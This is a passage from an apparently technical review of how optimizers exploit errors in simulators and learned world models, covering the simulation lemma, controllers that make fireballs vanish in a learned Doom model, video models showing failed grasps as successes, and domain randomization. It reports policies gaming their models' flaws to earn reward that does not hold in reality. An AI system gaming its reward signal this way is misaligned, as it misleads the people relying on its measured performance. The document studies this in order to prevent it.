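Almost any imperfect model is exploitable by this definition, so the label does not help anyone choose between a good simulator and a poor one. The paper therefore adds a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if it prefers one policy by more than ε while reality favors the other by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no such reversal is possible as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

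H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

The discount factor γ sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. The model's worst single-step error over all states and actions is δ. This error is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, and it ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one.

With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with an error of 0.01 is safe for 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon to 101 steps, which is only about nine times as long.

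The gain is this small partly because ε is held fixed. One unit of reward is about 9% of the most a policy can earn over 11 steps, but only 1% of the most it can earn over 101. If the designer instead tolerates reversals worth a tenth of the maximum, the same theory gives a horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 steps for the first model and about 1,100 for the second. The designer of a delivery robot can probably accept losses in proportion to the length of the job, but a designer worried about one catastrophic step cannot.

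The formula rests on the *simulation lemma*, a standard bound on the error in a policy's value when it is computed in an imperfect model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. If the model predicts rewards correctly, the original bound is δh(h − 1), where h is the effective horizon. One factor of h arises because errors accumulate with every step, and the other because each error can affect all later rewards.

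Lobel and Parr noticed that this overcounts. The original proof adds a fresh error of δ at every step, so the total can exceed 100%. They instead tracked how much the real and predicted futures still overlap. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains. This gives the best possible limit,

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

For an error of 0.01 and a horizon of 100, the old limit is 99 out of a maximum value of 100, which rules out almost nothing. The new limit is just under 50. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives its safe horizon from the new limit. If one policy is better by more than ε in the model, but the other is better by more than ε in reality, the model's value for at least one of them must be off by more than ε. Setting the new limit equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon H.

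The lemma also caps the harm an optimizer can do. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by at most twice the limit, because the model can overestimate the first policy's value by up to the limit and underestimate the second's by as much. This holds however powerful the optimizer is, because the lemma covers every policy.

The formula is hard to apply because δ is the worst error anywhere, including in states where nobody has collected data. If one wall is missing from the model's maze, δ equals 1, because the model gives probability 1 to a move that has probability 0 in reality. The safe horizon then drops to 1 + ε, barely more than one step, even if every other prediction is perfect. Average accuracy on recorded data doesn't provide a value of δ that is safe to use in the formula.

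### A reversal need not mislead the optimizer

The definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* involves two policies and two sets of dynamics, but no search. The theorem guarantees that the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but an optimizer may never compare those two. In the example with two adjustable numbers, an optimizer that follows the model's direction of improvement, (1, 0), gains 0.99 in reality for every 1.00 it gains in the model, and it has little reason to move in a direction that reverses the ranking. The optimizer's curse and the move into unfamiliar states are reasons to expect a search to find such an error.

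A reversal can also be small. The paper gives a few examples with three states and a horizon of 10, so the most a policy can earn is 10. In one exploitable pair, the largest reversal was 0.66, while the theoretical limit was 8.79. In another, it was 4.35 against a limit of 8.52. A third model had a worst-case error of 0.14 but produced no reversals among the policies considered, because its errors weakened the effect of every action without changing which was better. The limit is the best one available from δ alone, but δ does not measure whether the errors affect the choice between policies.

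Some systems optimize against a learned model without obvious exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that adjusts its actions to maximize predicted reward. On the task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual rewards differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that errors had little time to build up because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. However, this comparison covers only one task, and the paper says its models for other tasks may be less accurate.

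The 2026 theorems also cover only finite sets of states and actions, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Lobel and Parr leave that extension to later work. It would need a different measure of error, because δ depends only on whether predicted states are the same or different, not on how close they are. If a noise-free simulator predicts that a wheel will stop at 1.000 meters and it actually stops at 1.001, δ is already 1. Lobel and Parr point to related work that instead assumes nearby states lead to nearby outcomes, which suits physical motion better. That assumption is hardest to satisfy at contact, where a millimeter can make the difference between a gripper touching an object and missing it.

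## Does the same thing happen in learned world models?

The same thing happens in learned world models. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a video game, then evolved controllers that played only in the imitation. Their use of evolutionary search inside a learned model connects the experiment to evolutionary robotics. Some of the controllers scored almost perfectly in the imitation but did slightly worse in the real game than a policy that moved at random.

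The game is a variant of the shooter Doom. The player stands at one end of a room and can move left, move right or stay put while monsters at the other end shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 over 100 plays counts as solving the game.

### Vision, memory and controller

Ha and Schmidhuber built the player from three parts. The vision part is a network that compresses each 64-by-64-pixel image into a code of 64 numbers. The memory part, which is the world model, is a recurrent network that carries a summary of past events, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. It uses the current code, the player's action and the hidden state to predict the next code and whether the player has died. The controller computes a weighted sum of the code and the hidden state to determine which way the player moves.

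The vision and memory components together had about six million parameters. The controller had 1,088, roughly fifty times as many as Floreano and Mondada's Khepera controller but still few enough for an evolutionary search.

The team first recorded 10,000 games of random play and fitted the vision and memory networks to the recordings. Training did not use the real game after that. The memory network predicted a code, the controller chose a move in response, and the network predicted the next code. Each generation had 64 controllers, and each controller's fitness was its average score over 16 imagined games.

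### Making fireballs disappear

In early experiments, the search found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some imagined games. When a fireball did start to form, the player's movements made it vanish, which no movement can do in the real game.

The network had learned from recordings which codes tend to follow which, but it contained no rule about when monsters fire and did not reproduce the right number of monsters. The recordings came entirely from random play. Ha and Schmidhuber say that when a policy looks good in a learned model but fails in reality, it has usually reached states unlike those in the training data.

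Access to the hidden state made such policies easier to find. Inside the imitation, the network uses the hidden state to compute what happens next, and every action changes that state. The controller received the hidden state at every step, so selection could favor weights that steered the state toward futures without fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player the internal memory of the game engine instead of only the screen. In the real game, the network still supplies a hidden state, but it only summarizes what the player has seen, so changing it doesn't affect the monsters.

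Access to the hidden state made the imitation of Doom easier for the controller to exploit, but withholding it would have hurt performance. In a separate car-racing task, where the team trained controllers in the real environment, the average score was 632 with the vision code alone and 906 with the hidden state added.

### Scores in the model and in the game

The memory network predicts a probability for each possible next code, and the program draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the predicted probabilities unchanged. Lowering it makes the program choose the most likely codes more often, while raising it gives unlikely codes a greater chance. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

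| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | not given | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier result | not given | 820 ± 58 |

Choosing the temperature by the score in the model would have selected the worst controller for the game. The controller trained at 1.15 did best in the game, and it scored higher there than in the model because the extra randomness had made the model harder than the game. Raising the temperature is a form of randomization, and too much of it reduced performance, as too much noise did in the Khepera simulator. The controller trained at 1.30 played more consistently than the one trained at 1.15 but survived for less time on average. The ± figures describe the spread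 between plays, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the evolution.

The failure at 0.10 is not a clear case of exploitation, because at that temperature the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did. The network could not switch from the outcome in which they hold fire to the one in which they shoot. A random policy would have survived there too, so evolution could not select for dodging, and the controller first encountered fireballs in the real game. The result at 1.00 doesn't have this problem. There, the controller scored about a quarter lower in the real game than in the model. But a model can overestimate a policy by that much even when no search has selected for policies that benefit from its errors.

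### Telling exploitation from prediction error

To find out whether a search exploited a model, researchers need to measure the policy's score in both the model and reality, before and after the search. A gap between the two scores before the search is ordinary prediction error. If the gap widens while the policy trains in the model, the search has probably favored some of the model's mistakes.

Suppose a robot policy succeeds in 60% of attempts imagined by a world model and 50% of real ones. After training in the model, it succeeds in 95% of imagined attempts and 70% of real ones. The gap has grown from 10 to 25 percentage points, so about 15 points of the imagined gain did not carry over to the real robot, even though real success rose by 20 points. Exploitation and real improvement can therefore happen in the same run, and testing only on the real robot would show only the improvement.

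This comparison is imperfect, because a better policy may get further into a task and reach stages that the model happens to predict badly. But the comparison is much easier than correcting the model's errors and repeating the search. Ha and Schmidhuber came close to making it, but they did not report the random policy's score in the model, which would have shown how much of each gap existed before evolution began.

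### Reaching diamonds without playing Minecraft

Learned models have improved greatly since 2018, and training inside them can work well. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. It learned a world model from the recordings, learned to copy the human players, and then improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

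The task was to obtain a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig for ore. Hafner and colleagues tested the finished policy in 1,000 hour-long games, each starting in a new world with no equipment. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of the games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier system had obtained diamonds from recordings alone. A policy built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained only to copy the human players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. The imagined practice helped at every stage, and most with the hardest items.

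Better prediction is part of the explanation. Hafner and colleagues also had a player attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, inside several world models. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of an earlier model called Oasis. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures the player hadn't built. A policy rewarded for finished walls could score well in such a model by placing a few blocks and waiting.

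The training procedure also guarded against this kind of optimism. Half of the training clips were chosen at random from the recordings, and the other half showed players accomplishing one of the tasks. The successful clips are useful for learning what to do, but they contain too few failures to teach a model the consequences of actions. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the model's predictions only on the random clips, "to avoid optimistic generations". They also started each imagined run from a recorded situation and penalized the policy for straying too far from human play.

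The success rates come from the actual game, so they are good evidence that the policy transferred. They don't measure how much of the imagined reward was false, since a policy can transfer well and still have learned some behaviors that earn reward only in the model. Minecraft is also a favorable case, because its rules are fixed and a block is either broken or intact.

### Failed grasps shown as successes

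Current video models of robots are much better at predicting the robot than the objects it handles. In October 2026, Duan, Chen and colleagues tested seven of them in *WorldOracle*. They gave each model the first image of a recorded episode and the exact sequence of movements that followed, then compared the generated video with what had really happened. The episodes included picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. The main recordings lasted around two minutes each, and about 40% of the attempts in them failed.

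Over the first 30 seconds, one of the models, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano, scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the robot's arm but only 45.4 for the object's. Another, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven scored higher on the arm or hand than on the object. This is unsurprising, because the movement commands largely determine where the arm goes, but what happens to a piece of fruit depends on contact, which the model has to infer.

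In one example from the benchmark, the real gripper closed beside the fruit and came up empty, while the generated video showed it holding the fruit. Duan and colleagues also measured how often the generated outcomes matched descriptions of the real ones, such as which fruit was in which basket. The best model on their main robot scored 72.5 for the first 30 seconds and 60.3 for whole episodes, and Cosmos 3 Nano scored 53.1 and 33.4. These scores also count objects the robot did not touch and treat a false failure the same as a false success, so they don't measure how often a model invents a grasp. In another example, the robot closed every drawer, but the generated video showed one open.

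The direction of a world model's errors matters to an optimizer, and *DreamTrue* (2026) provides some evidence about it. It replayed 240 action sequences from four robot policies in world models and compared the outcomes with those in a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality. For a policy with true success rate x, the baseline model's predicted success rate followed the line 0.919x + 0.087. A policy that never succeeded would therefore appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while the prediction for a perfect policy would be nearly right. The excess came mostly from failed grasps that the model showed as completed. A model trained further to follow the robot's actions more faithfully had almost no overall bias, though its predictions were still off by about 7 percentage points on average.

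Learned world models do not always overestimate success. The video model that Google DeepMind built from Veo, for instance, predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. But a model can easily learn to predict success too often, because most robot recordings are demonstrations by skilled human operators. If a piece of fruit rises nearly every time the gripper closes near it, a model can predict its training videos well without learning exactly where the fingers have to be. Duan and colleagues deliberately included failed or clumsy attempts in their own training recordings, about 20% of the total, so that models could learn what bad movements lead to.

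### Why a bias toward success attracts a search

Suppose a careful grasp really works 90% of the time and a hasty one 40%, but the model predicts success for half the grasps that would fail. The predicted success rates are then 95% and 70%. The careful grasp still ranks first, but its advantage shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25.

Now suppose the robot can fit three independent hasty attempts into the time that one careful grasp takes. In the model, at least one attempt succeeds 97% of the time, so the hasty method scores higher. In reality, at least one succeeds only 78% of the time, and the careful grasp is better. The model's bias is the same for every failure, but it helps the hasty method more because that method fails more often.

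Wrongly predicting failure usually does less damage than wrongly predicting success, because it doesn't reward a policy for failing in reality. If the model shows some successful hasty grasps as failures, the search drops the hasty method, and the robot at worst misses a useful shortcut. The loss is larger when the model wrongly predicts failure for the best method available, because the search then selects a worse one.

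World models also fail to reproduce the conditions that make a policy fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran fixed policies inside seven world models and compared the results with a reference simulator. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a small change, such as moving or turning an object, had cut a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the drop. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced success from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven models predicted any drop, each of 20 points, and four predicted an improvement.

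The 95% figure shows that the models were insensitive to these changes, but not that they were optimistic. The researchers had picked pairs with large changes, so a model that ignored the scene completely would also have understated every one of them. Insensitivity is still a problem when training a policy, because the search can't favor a reliable method over a fragile one if the model scores them alike.

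The models were also unreliable at ranking policies. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's predicted success rates for five policies with the rates in the reference simulator. The best model had an average correlation of 0.60, and the next best had 0.26. Rerunning the simulator gave 0.94, so chance variation explains little of the disagreement.

None of these tests used policies or movements that had been optimized in the model being tested, so they measure prediction error. They identify errors that a search could exploit, but they don't show that a search did exploit them.

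### Training robots on imagined practice

Several research groups now train robot policies inside world models that generate video. They usually start with a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and train it to copy human demonstrations. The policy then practices in the world model, and a second network estimates whether each generated attempt succeeded. Because that network receives only the generated video, a grasp that the world model wrongly shows as successful earns the same reward as one that would work on a real robot.

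Developers of these systems treat exploitation as a practical concern. *WoVR* (2026) shows a case in which the model generated a video of a successful grasp but the real robot failed, and it warns that such videos give the policy false success signals. *HaWMPO* (2026) explicitly describes exploitation, warning that the policy may learn to use the model's biases instead of learning movements that work. Both add safeguards against misleading rollouts, and *WoVR* reports better performance in simulation and on several real robots. The failed grasp shows that false rewards occur, but one case can't establish how much of a policy's success in the model depends on them.

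Practicing inside the model also exposes a policy to more of the model's errors than replaying recorded movements does, because each generated image affects the next action, which affects the next image. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, measures how much of an agent's real performance remains when the model's predictions replace what the agent would normally see. Reka argues that current tests, which check whether the video is realistic or whether the agent reaches goals inside the model, do not measure this.

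Real-robot results from November 2026 show that training in a flawed world model can still improve a policy. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports training a policy for a two-armed robot inside a world model fitted to 80 real interaction recordings. Averaged over four tasks, real success rose by 20 percentage points over the policy that had only copied demonstrations. Training in a less accurate version of the model, without the paper's corrections to its physical predictions, raised success by 8 points.

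Exploitation could explain part of that 12-point difference. The uncorrected model may have rewarded grasps that fail in reality, so that some of the practice went into learning them. Problems such as blurry objects or inconsistent rewards may also have slowed learning without favoring any particular mistake. If the policy exploited the uncorrected model, its success in that model should have risen well beyond its real success during training. If learning was merely slow, both should have improved only a little.

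## Does randomizing unreliable details prevent exploitation?

Randomization prevents a policy from exploiting the details that the designer chose to vary, within the chosen range. It gives much weaker protection against exploitation of everything else. The reasoning comes from *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997), published two years after the Khepera noise experiments. At the time, most builders of robot simulators tried to copy everything that might affect the robot. Jakobi argued that a simulator has to be accurate only about what a controller relies on, and that the designer can decide in advance what that will be.

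### Two conditions for transfer

The designer first picks a small set of features that is enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands and how the sensors respond to a straight wall. Jakobi called this the *base set*. Every simulator also contains *implementation aspects*, which have no basis in reality and only fill gaps so that the program can run. These are easy to miss. For example, a designer may know only that a camera pixel reads between 0 and 13 when it points at a dark wall. The program still has to return one number, and if it always returns 7, a controller can come to depend on that value.

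Jakobi argued that a controller will transfer if it depends only on the base set and tolerates errors in the simulator's model of it. To enforce the first condition, the simulator varies every implementation aspect from trial to trial, so widely that a controller relying on one would do well in some trials and badly in others. To enforce the second, it also varies the modeled features slightly, by about as much as the designer thinks they could be wrong. Each controller's fitness is its average over several trials, which favors controllers that do well in all of them.

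Unreliable details have to change between trials, not only during them, because a controller can rely on noise that is equally strong in every trial, as the light seeker did.

Jakobi's boldest claim was that a simulator built this way can be as inaccurate or incomplete as the designer likes. However, a cruder simulator needs more variation, and with too much variation no controller does well reliably. A bad simulator therefore tends to cause failure during evolution, where it does less harm, rather than on the robot. This holds only if the designer has found all the implementation aspects, which Jakobi considered the hardest part. The variants of each aspect should also have nothing in common that a controller could use. Jakobi admitted that this is difficult to ensure, and relied on it being much easier to evolve controllers that ignore an unreliable feature than ones that exploit it.

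### A maze, a triangle and eight legs

Jakobi's first test was a memory task. A Khepera robot drove up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a light on one side, and had to turn toward that side at the junction. His simulator, about 300 lines of code, modeled an endless straight corridor instead of a T-maze. Partway through each trial, it moved the robot into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. This matched a real junction except behind the robot, where the simulator had a wall and a real maze has an opening. For that stretch of wall, the simulator returned high sensor readings in some trials, low ones in others, and random ones in still others. It also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23 cm, its length from 40 to 60 cm, and the robot's starting angle.

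Evolution took about four hours and covered 17 months of simulated driving. Jakobi then ran an evolved controller 60 times in real mazes of three widths, and it turned the right way every time. The narrowest maze was 11 cm wide, so the controller also handled a width slightly outside its training range.

The second robot hung from a frame and used a camera to move toward a white triangle rather than a white square. Jakobi's colleagues had earlier evolved controllers on the real machine. These succeeded about 80% of the time in suitable lighting but failed completely under "disco lights", a set of lamps that switched on and off at different rates. Jakobi's simulator specified only how the robot moved and that pixels read 0 to 13 on a dark wall and 14 to 15 on a white shape. Within those ranges, the readings flickered in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant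 in the rest. Under the real disco lights, the resulting controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials.

This does not show that the randomized simulator was better for evolution than reality was, because Jakobi also changed the type of neural network. The earlier type had repeatedly failed in his simulator, apparently because it could not handle so much variation.

*Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) describes evolving controllers in simulation for an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors. Jakobi made the simulator realistic only for good walking, because colliding legs and a dragging belly are very hard to simulate and a robot that walks well has neither. In the simulator, every leg pushed the robot along, even when raised, but higher legs pushed less. The fastest way to move under this false rule was to lift the legs that were swinging the wrong way and plant the others,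 which is also how a real robot should walk. After about 3,500 generations and 14 hours of computing, the evolved controllers made the real robot walk and avoid obstacles. Jakobi gave no measurements of the real robot's performance, partly because its legs had no position sensors.

The walking experiment used no random variation. It instead supports designing the test so that exploiting the model's errors still leads to good behavior. Jakobi warned that this approach may not help when nobody can predict which physics a successful behavior will involve.

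Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, objected that he had given no general method for choosing what to vary or how. They said that his technique often takes many experiments and much fine-tuning, and is especially hard to apply to legged robots. His successes do rest on detailed knowledge of the machines. For example, the camera robot had a slightly warped mirror and loose drive belts, and he chose his variations to cover both.

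### Domain randomization

Around 2017, researchers in deep reinforcement learning took up a similar technique, *domain randomization*. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces its history. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a vision system entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Other researchers soon also varied mass, friction and delays. By 2019, policies trained this way could turn objects in a robot hand and manipulate a Rubik's Cube. For the cube, OpenAI's training program automatically widened the ranges of the randomized values as the policy improved.

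Domain randomization usually starts from a full simulator and varies some of its settings around their best estimates. Jakobi started from a very small simulator and tried to make everything in it useless to the controller except the few features it modeled reliably. Domain randomization therefore enforces his first condition, that the controller rely only on those features, less strictly, because the controller can still exploit any setting that stays fixed.

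Real flights by small racing drones provide some of the clearest recent evidence. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, estimated the physical parameters of a 3-inch and a 5-inch drone from flight data. They then trained policies for each drone, either with all parameters fixed at these estimates (0%) or with each varied by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. Each policy made three 12-second flights around a track of gates, and the table gives the number of gates it passed.

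| Variation in training | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |

The policies trained without variation earned the highest simulated rewards on both drones but performed by far the worst in reality. Adding 10% variation recovered most of the lost real-world performance. More variation narrowed the remaining gap between simulation and reality but made the drones slower. As variation rose from 10% to 30%, the average real speed fell from 7.1 to 6.4 m/s on the small drone and from 8.7 to 7.0 m/s on the large one.

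Randomization also did not protect policies outside their training range. In simulation, policies trained for one drone crashed in nearly every run on the other, even when training varied the parameters by 30%, because the two drones' parameter ranges did not overlap. A policy trained on ranges wide enough for both drones could fly both, but it passed only 31 real gates on the small one.

Some of the same researchers later won a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where their drones beat three human world champions. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes policies trained with most parameters varying by 40% or 50%. During the fastest lap, the drone stayed stable even though the measured forces sometimes differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30%.

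Before the real flights, the team tested each policy in 100 simulated ones. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates predicted real crashes poorly. At the race, each drone had to estimate its position from its own camera, and the simulator did not accurately model the errors in those estimates. These errors caused some of the real crashes, and varying the drone's physics by 50% could not account for them.

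### Measuring first

Randomizing over wide ranges can also be a poor substitute for measurement. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained policies to control a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a hidden mass and rod length stood in for reality. The initial guess was 1.0 for both, and the true values were 2.0 and 1.5. Scores were negative, and higher scores were better.

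A policy trained on the initial guess scored −771. Varying both parameters from 0.3 to 3.0, a range that included the truth, gave −749, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Estimating the parameters from ten runs of the "real" pendulum gave −344. Adding a range of 50% around such estimates lowered the score by at least 165 points. Rizvi and Tomar suggest that a policy trained to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one, although the policies with the widest ranges may also have needed more training.

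The pendulum simulators used the same equations, so measuring two numbers could remove almost all the error. A drone's equations leave out some of the physics, so no choice of parameters makes them exact. This may explain why drone policies trained on measured values alone failed. Rizvi and Tomar make the same distinction and recommend measuring what one can and randomizing what remains uncertain.

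He and Xu report a similar lesson from a four-legged robot in 2018. Varying its dynamics was not enough, and the policy transferred only after researchers also improved the simulator's model of the motors.

A theoretical result also favors keeping the range small. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites an earlier proof of an upper limit on the performance lost to the reality gap when training draws evenly from N candidate simulators. The limit grows as N³ log N, so going from 10 candidates to 100 raises it 2,000-fold, though the actual loss may be far smaller. The paper studies an alternative in which recordings from the real system determine how often each simulator appears in training.

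### The range is itself a model

Suppose a wheeled robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s and scores more the later it brakes, but loses so much for a crash that the best policy never crashes. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor, and g is 9.81 m/s². That distance is 0.25 m at a friction of 0.8, 0.31 m at 0.65, 0.41 m at 0.5 and 0.68 m at 0.3.

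If the simulator fixes friction at 0.65, the winning policy brakes about 0.32 m from the wall and crashes on a real floor with friction of 0.5. If friction varies between 0.5 and 0.8, the winner brakes at about 0.42 m and is safe on every floor in that range. On a floor with friction of 0.3, it hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s, because training never included such a floor and the search favored policies that left no extra margin. Randomization stops the policy from relying on a single friction value, but the policy still relies on friction staying above the bottom of the range.

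Extending the friction range down to 0.3 makes the robot brake 0.69 m from the wall on every floor, even where 0.26 m would be enough. Extending it to 0.05, which is as slippery as ice, would require a braking distance of 4.1 m, so a robot starting 3 m from the wall could never safely reach 2 m/s.

Even within the randomized range, protection depends on how controllers are scored. Domain randomization normally maximizes the average score, so if crashes lower the score only slightly, the winning controller might brake at 0.35 m and crash on just over a quarter of the range. Some variants, described by He and Xu, train for the worst cases instead. This makes sense when failure is serious, but otherwise it sacrifices performance unnecessarily.

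Now suppose the real brakes take a tenth of a second to act, and the simulator doesn't model this delay. The robot travels another 20 cm before it slows, so at a friction of 0.5 it needs 0.61 m to stop. The policy trained on 0.5 to 0.8 crashes even though the friction is within its training range. Randomization could not have included the delay, because the simulator had none. The policy trained down to 0.3 stops in time, but only because the extra distance it allows for slippery floors happens to cover the delay as well.

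Wide ranges probably help real robots partly through accidents of this kind, and the racing drone's stability under unexpected forces may be an example. This works only when the missing detail has much the same effect as a randomized one. Varying friction, for example, cannot reproduce the error of a camera that registers a glass wall as open space.

Automatic methods do not solve this problem. The program that widened the ranges for the Rubik's Cube did so based on how well the policy performed at their edges, so the final ranges reflected the policy's ability as well as what designers knew about the robot. *Physical AI* notes that such a program can adjust only the parameters someone selected for it. People have to choose new parameters for each field. For example, *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which applies randomization to AI agents that use software tools, varies noisy text, temporary errors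 from online services and irrelevant tools.

The form of the variation matters as well as its size. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, recorded two light sensors side by side and found that their readings often rose and fell together, with a correlation of 85% when a lamp was two feet away. Simulators of the time gave each sensor independent noise. Meeden evolved Khepera controllers in simulation with either independent noise or a mixture of shared and independent noise, then continued their evolution on the real robot. With 5% noise overall, the mixture led to a final score of 0.795 on the real robot, against 0.763 for independent noise. With 10%, the two did about equally well.

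A small error in the randomization range can make a policy unsafe when safety depends on a strict limit. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet domain randomization selects a policy that is unsafe on the real system. The simulators all underestimate the danger of the more rewarding action. For example, they might all put the risk of damage just below a 5% limit when the real risk is just above it. Varying the simulators more does not help if they all still err in the same direction.

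### Varying a learned world model

A learned world model has no friction setting to randomize, because whatever it has learned about friction is spread across its weights. A designer has to vary something else, such as the sampling temperature, which Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted in their learned model of Doom, or the network itself.

*Dropout's Dream Land* (Wellmer and Kwok, 2021) used *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Researchers usually apply dropout only while training a network, but Wellmer and Kwok also kept it on while a controller practiced inside the finished model. They changed the selection at every step, so the controller trained in a huge number of slightly different models. Average survival in the real Doom game rose from 849 to 933 steps, and the score in a car-racing game rose from 399 to 625. Each figure comes from one selected controller,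 so it is unclear how much the results would vary across training runs.

In the racing game, the model trained with dropout predicted less accurately than the ordinary one, so the gain did not come from better predictions. Wellmer and Kwok think the variation made the model's errors harder to exploit.

The variation still had to leave the task intact. Applying dropout to a model that had not been trained with it reduced the Doom score to 339 and the racing score to about that of random driving. Too high a dropout rate also hurt performance. Training two separate models and switching between them brought no real improvement, apparently because the controller had to work with two unrelated internal codes.

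In Doom, changing the dropout selection at every step worked better than changing it once per game (933 against 786), whereas Jakobi advised varying details between trials. Wellmer and Kwok attribute the result to the far larger number of models the controller encountered. A controller could in principle learn to rely on dropout that changes at every step, but in these games the extra variety seems to have mattered more.

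A designer can also hide random parts of the input. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) masked some sensors or internal features while training world models for six driving and navigation tasks. Learning was slower at first, but final scores were similar or slightly better and varied less.

Random changes to a network may still miss the errors that matter. If the training recordings contain no failed grasps, every version of the model may predict that the gripper holds the fruit. A designer who suspects this could, for example, make some predicted grasps slip and vary how often they slip from one rollout to the next. This is close to Jakobi's method, and it again requires knowing what the model gets wrong.

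*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which of a world model's errors caused a policy to do worse in reality than the model predicted. The method replays a recorded real rollout many times, substituting the model's prediction for the real event at some of the steps. If a substitution restores the score, the model's error at those steps caused the loss.

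In one test, ordinary Pong served as the world model, and a version whose screen sometimes went black served as reality. The policy's score fell from 21 to 15. The screen went black on 15 steps, but only two of them caused the loss, which came more than 50 steps later. The program found both by repeatedly dividing the rollout of about 1,860 steps in half and discarding the parts that made no difference. The method starts from a real failure, so it can reveal an unlisted detail only after that detail has made a policy fail.

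## How should scarce real-world tests be spent?

A real test can reveal a simulator error that nobody anticipated, which randomization cannot do. But real robots are slow and they break, so a search that tries thousands of controllers in simulation may have only ten or twenty real trials. If researchers save those trials until the end and the winning controller fails on the robot, they have already focused the search on a region where the simulator is wrong.

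Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2012), in *The Transferability Approach*, used real-world trials during the search to learn which simulated behaviors to distrust.

### Estimating the mismatch

Mouret and colleagues explain the method with a four-legged robot that has eight motors. Two numbers between 0 and 1 set the robot's gait, and each gait is scored by the distance the robot covers in ten seconds. Gaits evolved only in simulation averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some gaits transferred and others barely moved the robot.

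Only two numbers varied between gaits, so the team could map the whole search space with 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one that mattered. Part of one simulated peak overlapped the real peak, and gaits in that overlap covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. For the method to work, the simulator must be right about some good gaits, but it can be wrong about most of the others.

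An ordinary user cannot run 5,500 real trials, so the method estimates where the overlap is. It starts by running a few controllers on the robot and comparing each real run with the simulated run of the same controller. For the four-legged robot, the mismatch D was the sum of the squared distances between the real and simulated positions of the body's center along the way. The program then estimates the mismatch of every other controller by *inverse distance weighting*, which averages the measured mismatches and gives more weight to tested controllers that behave similarly. In its usual form, the estimate for a controller x is

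D̂(x) = [ Σ D(xᵢ)/dᵢ² ] / [ Σ 1/dᵢ² ]

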